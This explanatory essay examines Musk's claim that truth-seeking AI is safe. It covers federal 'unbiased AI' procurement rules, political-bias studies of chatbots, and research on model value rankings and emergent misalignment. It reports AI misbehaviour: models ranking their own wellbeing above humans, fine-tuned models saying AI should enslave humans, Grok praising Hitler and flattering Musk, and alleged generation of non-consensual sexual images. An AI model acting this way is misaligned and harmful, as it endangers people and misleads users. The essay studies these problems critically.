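Musk's remedy is weaker than his diagnosis. The Jenner question shows why, because it has no factual answer. Everyone agrees that nuclear war would kill huge numbers of people and that misgendering can hurt. Gemini's answer failed in how it weighed these harms. A developer who wants a plain "yes" has to train the model to weigh them differently, which means teaching it a moral judgement. Musk could reply that moral truths exist and that a good enough truth-seeker would discover them. That is a respectable position in philosophy, but he would also need to show that a machine that discovered such truths would care about them.

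Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds the opposite, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Knowledge is useful for pursuing any of these goals. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* notes that people mostly want truth because it lets them make useful predictions. On this view, accuracy is not a sign of good intentions, because an AI that wanted to wipe out humanity would also need accurate beliefs about virology and power grids.

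Musk came close to conceding this in his 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that even physicists in the Soviet Union or Nazi Germany must have been "very truth-seeking" to make their technology work, citing the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Patel pointed out that von Braun then helped the Nazis. Musk answered that someone stuck in a system with no escape will "do physics within that system". That may excuse the engineer, but his rockets still harmed people.

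Curiosity is supposed to fill the gap, but Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also study happy people until it had learned enough and then move on. Yudkowsky and Soares add that healthy, free people are not an efficient way to use resources to produce truths.

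Musk's comparison with Mars doesn't resolve this. Humans may well be more interesting than rocks, but a system designed to make the world as interesting as possible would compare them with everything it could build from the same matter. Musk told Patel that robots would be less interesting because they would all be the same. Mowshowitz replied that an AI aiming for variety could make the robots different.

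Even if the right kind of curiosity would protect people, a developer would still have to instill it in the AI. Alexander imagines a model that explores Guatemala and the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity, but whose real goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training an AI for truth-seeking does not make it robustly care about truth. Alexander was more dismissive of the Waluigi effect. He noted in 2023 that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and that it had not flipped into praising Hitler. If the effect were real, a maximally curious AI could presumably flip into a maximally incurious one.

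Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas a machine built to be curious above all would have no reason to obey. Musk in effect replies that orders won't work for long. He told Patel he does not expect people to stay in control of a machine far more intelligent than they are, so the best anyone can do is try to give it the right values.

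Musk said he would emphasise to Grok that "that's your daddy" and that it should not forget to "expand human consciousness". He chose this value and wants to build it in, which is what he criticised in 2023 when he asked whose morality a programmer would use. He also now expects people to be a tiny share of all intelligence and only hopes they will be "along for the ride", which is hard to reconcile with his "team human" remarks to Peterson.

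Asking whose truth an AI should tell is as awkward as asking whose morality it should follow. Some disputes have clear answers. For example, a model that depicts black soldiers in Hitler's army is wrong. But someone has to choose which sources to trust when experts disagree, and which claims count as facts. The US federal government has now taken on part of that job.

### "Truth-seeking" becomes a federal requirement

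On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order objects to an AI model's answer that a user should not misgender someone "even if necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse". It doesn't name the model, but Gizmodo connected the passage to Gemini and called the test "a deeply dumb exercise".

The order covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate private ones. It sets two requirements. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan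 judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The first label is Musk's phrase and the misgendering example is his favourite, but that doesn't prove the idea came from him. He had publicly fallen out with Trump the month before, and conservatives had been sharing the Gemini answer for more than a year. The order also omits his central claim, since it treats biased AI as an unreliable product rather than a threat to human survival.

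The detailed rules came on 11 December 2025, in Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Russell Vought, who directs the White House Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Sellers must hand over, at a minimum:

- an acceptable use policy
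- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Agencies can ask for more information if the planned use calls for it, such as system prompts, details of content filters or the results of bias tests that use matched pairs of political questions. They can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. Vought set no passing score and no list of approved facts, so in practice meeting the "truth-seeking" requirement mostly means submitting paperwork. That is probably better than having officials grade answers one by one. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent the rules to its purchasing staff in a letter.

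The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, drafted a standard contract clause built on the same principles. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version that took effect on 19 October 2026 drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time.

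Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the cuts. She thought they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and in contracts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was warier in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026). She did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and she feared that officials could call some content ideological and refuse to work with the company behind it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the final wording leaves less room for "political weaponization" than the drafts did, though an official could still use it to pressure a company.

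The Pentagon has followed the original order more closely. On 20 October 2026 its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, reminded purchasing officials that compliance is mandatory and sent them template language for tenders and contracts, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Individual branches can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. Vought's guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless his office extends it, but the executive order has no end date.

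## What experiments and Grok's own record show

The federal rules depend on buyers being able to tell a politically biased model from a neutral one. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested models for political bias in several ways, and Grok came out as the most left-leaning of the major models, the only right-leaning one, or among the most balanced, depending on the test.

### Measuring political lean

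For the largest study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They showed pairs of answers, without naming the models, to 10,007 Americans and gathered 180,126 ratings. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw the least slant in Google's models and the most in OpenAI's. After another run of the study in late summer 2025, Hall reported in *AI’s Political Architecture* that Grok scored as the most left-slanted of the major models.

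These ratings measure perceived slant. A reader who dislikes an accurate answer may call it biased, so a high score doesn't show that a model said anything false.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether chatbots help both political sides equally well. It used 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, such as one for each party's healthcare policy, and a Claude model graded the responses. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97) and two Claude models (95 and 94), and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 (89) and Meta's Llama 4 (66).

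Hall objects to companies grading their own models, because a biased model may not detect its own bias. That is a fair worry about Claude's score, but it matters less for Grok's, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to favor a competitor. The two results are also compatible, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when someone asks it an open question.

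In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler differences in tone and effort. In their example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping attack on Christianity when asked, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique. They scored each model on how evenly it framed matched topics and how fully it helped with each. Among seven leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast came first, with an average of 67.5 per cent, and Grok 4.3 came last, with 48.4 per cent. A result for one version of Grok is therefore weak evidence about the next. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, has advised xAI on safety, but these mixed results don't appear to favour the company.

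By contrast, *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models through extended role-play, found that seven of its eight models leaned left and only Grok leaned right.

### What a word limit can do

The Washington Post ran the best-known test of 2026, described in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The newspaper put more than two dozen of the Dartmouth and Stanford questions to six models and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers. Grok 4.3 did so in 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

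*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of this test on two of the models. It removed the newspaper's conditions step by step, and the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell each time:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
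| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

On the "fringe" questions, the Post assigned one party a position that few of its members hold. One such question was whether America should conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans don't want that either, so a "no" is weak evidence of left-wing bias.

Under stricter scoring, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers in the fairest condition still showed some preference for the left-leaning side, usually a mild one. The rerun did not include Grok, so nobody knows how far its 40 per cent would have fallen.

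In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's own. The Decoder infers that someone at the company deliberately adjusted the model on at least some subjects. It attributes Grok's left-leaning answers on other topics to training on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has direct evidence.

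### Why questionnaires and conversations disagree

Many studies test models with political quizzes made for people instead of open questions. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution, reports how seven chatbots did on this test and on a shorter quiz from the Pew Research Center. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since a 2024 analysis, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

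Developers often fine-tune chatbots to qualify their political answers or to set out both sides. When a test permits only four replies, those qualifications disappear, and a slight preference for "agree" counts as agreement. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reports that models gave different answers when researchers stopped forcing them to choose, forced them in a different way, or merely paraphrased the question.

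In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to average out such accidents. They gave the Political Compass to eight open models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average. But asking a model to reason in its own words before choosing systematically shifted its position. They also warn that a score near the centre doesn't prove moderation, because a model that answers at random also scores there under their method.

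Open questions can also miss a political lean. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a model that always describes both sides but picks the left-wing policy whenever it has to choose. The Post would score it as balanced, but a quiz would not. The quiz result would matter more to a company that lets the model make decisions than to someone reading its explanation of tax policy.

These studies support Musk's initial complaint that most chatbots lean left. They also show that a company can try to avoid this and largely fail. They contain no evidence that a left-leaning chatbot is more likely to hurt anyone.

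### Trading lives for lives

Musk's fear that a model might learn a warped ranking of values has firmer support. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated each question with the options swapped, because models often favour whichever comes first.

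From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more often the model prefers it. Each utility has an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If a model chose at random or went in circles, no set of numbers would fit well. The fit improved as models grew, and in the largest ones fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular.

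To compare lives, the team varied the number of people saved (*N*) in each country and fitted a utility curve, U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rate was about ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

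The logarithm turns small gaps between curves into large ratios. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, a gap of 2.3*a* between them gives a ratio of ten to one. The ratios also depend on the wording of the question. The model is asked which state of the world it would prefer, but isn't told that saving one group means letting the other die. When a critic added that, GPT-4o's ratio of American to Japanese lives fell to 1.7, from about 6.2 in his own run with the original wording. One of the paper's authors replied that the team had meant to compare pieces of news, and that rates came much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering.

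*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also reports mixed results. Models ranked 50 outcomes in nearly the same order whatever setting the researchers described, with an average correlation of 0.96. The exchange rates were much less stable. The rate between money and a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. In a school setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, but in most other settings it did so for none of them.

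Models do learn rankings of human lives that nobody would openly defend, but "ten American lives" is not a fixed value in GPT-4o. The rankings also don't imply hostility. A model that values one life at a tenth of another still ranks both people living above either one dying, which is far from Musk's scenario of an AI that kills everyone to prevent misgendering.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models from different companies had more similar values the larger they were, and they suspect the cause is overlapping pretraining data. If they are right, much of the problem comes from that data, and less from the cause Musk gives, developers rewarding politically correct answers. The bias also doesn't always run in the "woke" direction. Phan and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model, valued every non-white group below white people. After they trained it to treat left- and right-wing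 topics alike, its valuations moved much closer to equal.

When another researcher ran the life-trading test on newer models, Grok 4 Fast was the only one that valued people about equally across race and sex. He believed Musk's company, xAI, had done this on purpose. If so, a developer can correct a model that ranks lives by race or sex, though the test's weaknesses apply to this favourable result too.

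### Narrow training, broad damage

Musk also assumes that a fault taught in one area will spread to others. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that this can happen by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests said that the insecure code was for a security class, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

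Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they disagree about how common it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Stopping the training early usually avoided it and kept over 90 per cent of the skill the developer wanted. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

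The most informative follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), traces the misalignment to a pattern of internal activity that exists before the harmful fine-tuning and resembles a character the model can play. When the researchers blocked this pattern during fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the original pattern to a model without the harmful fine-tuning was enough to produce misaligned answers.

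This gives some support to the Waluigi effect, which Alexander had dismissed in 2023. A model does seem to learn a villain character from its training text, and in these experiments a little training on bad advice brought it out. For the Waluigi effect to hold, training a model to behave well would have to bring it out too. Nobody in these studies fine-tuned a model on polite evasions about pronouns to see whether it became dangerous. That experiment would test Musk's claim directly, and it would not be hard to run.

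The Llama experiment comes closest to testing Musk's remedy. After the financial training had damaged the model, the researchers adjusted its internal activity towards honesty. Its score on an honesty test rose from 46.2 per cent to as much as 79.4, well above the 56.3 it had before the damage. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7 per cent to between 20.8 and 24.2. Making the model more honest than it was originally therefore reduced its harmful answers substantially but did not eliminate them.

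### What moved Grok

Grok is an example of how such faults arise in a product with millions of users. In December 2023, Peterson complained that it was nearly as woke as ChatGPT. Both he and Musk blamed the training text, The Decoder reported, and that is still the most likely cause. Peterson trusted Musk, unlike OpenAI, not to add "virtue-signaling philosophical idiocy" on top of it. Musk promised improvement, but it seems to have come slowly, since American raters judged Grok the most left-slanted major model almost two years later.

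By then xAI had tried a quicker method. In July 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", a frequent concern of Musk's. The New York Times compared Grok's answers to a set of political questions in May and July and found that more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. The newspaper traced the changes to edits in Grok's system prompt. Brookings thought fine-tuning more likely, but an overnight change fits a prompt edit better. In either case, the answer changed because Musk disliked the old one and not because of new evidence, which is hard to reconcile with truth-seeking.

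On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company apologised four days later and blamed a change to the code around the bot, which had given it outdated instructions for 16 hours. Those instructions were to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to fear offending people who are politically correct, which led it to echo extremists. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

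xAI's account is credible as far as it goes, and it puts the blame on the instructions and not on the underlying model. Those instructions could only bring out material that the model had already learned, though, much as in the persona experiments. The episode also reverses Musk's prediction. Grok's worst public failure followed an attempt to make it less politically correct.

In November 2025 Grok began praising Musk extravagantly, telling users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to draw out a bad answer. That could explain individual posts, but the underlying cause is less clear than in July. A year later Grok criticised Musk on X for the company he kept, according to *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026). Neither episode reveals a settled attitude to Musk,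 since Grok has both flattered and criticised him.

### Safety at Grok's owner

The most serious complaints about Grok now concern sexual images rather than its politics. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and Grok's maker, by then named SpaceX Super Intelligence. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's claim that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users to a lagging product. The states say that Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent, including child sexual abuse material, and that millions of people were victims. The courts have not ruled on these claims.

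If they are true, the harm came from a commercial decision to remove limits. An AI that tells the truth about everything could still produce such images, because a request for a picture isn't a question of fact. Musk's argument covers what a model believes and values, but not what it should refuse to make.

When former employees criticised the company's safety work in early 2026, Musk answered that safety was everyone's job. Shared responsibility can work if staff who see a problem can stop a release. New Mexico's lawsuit, which names Musk personally, alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).
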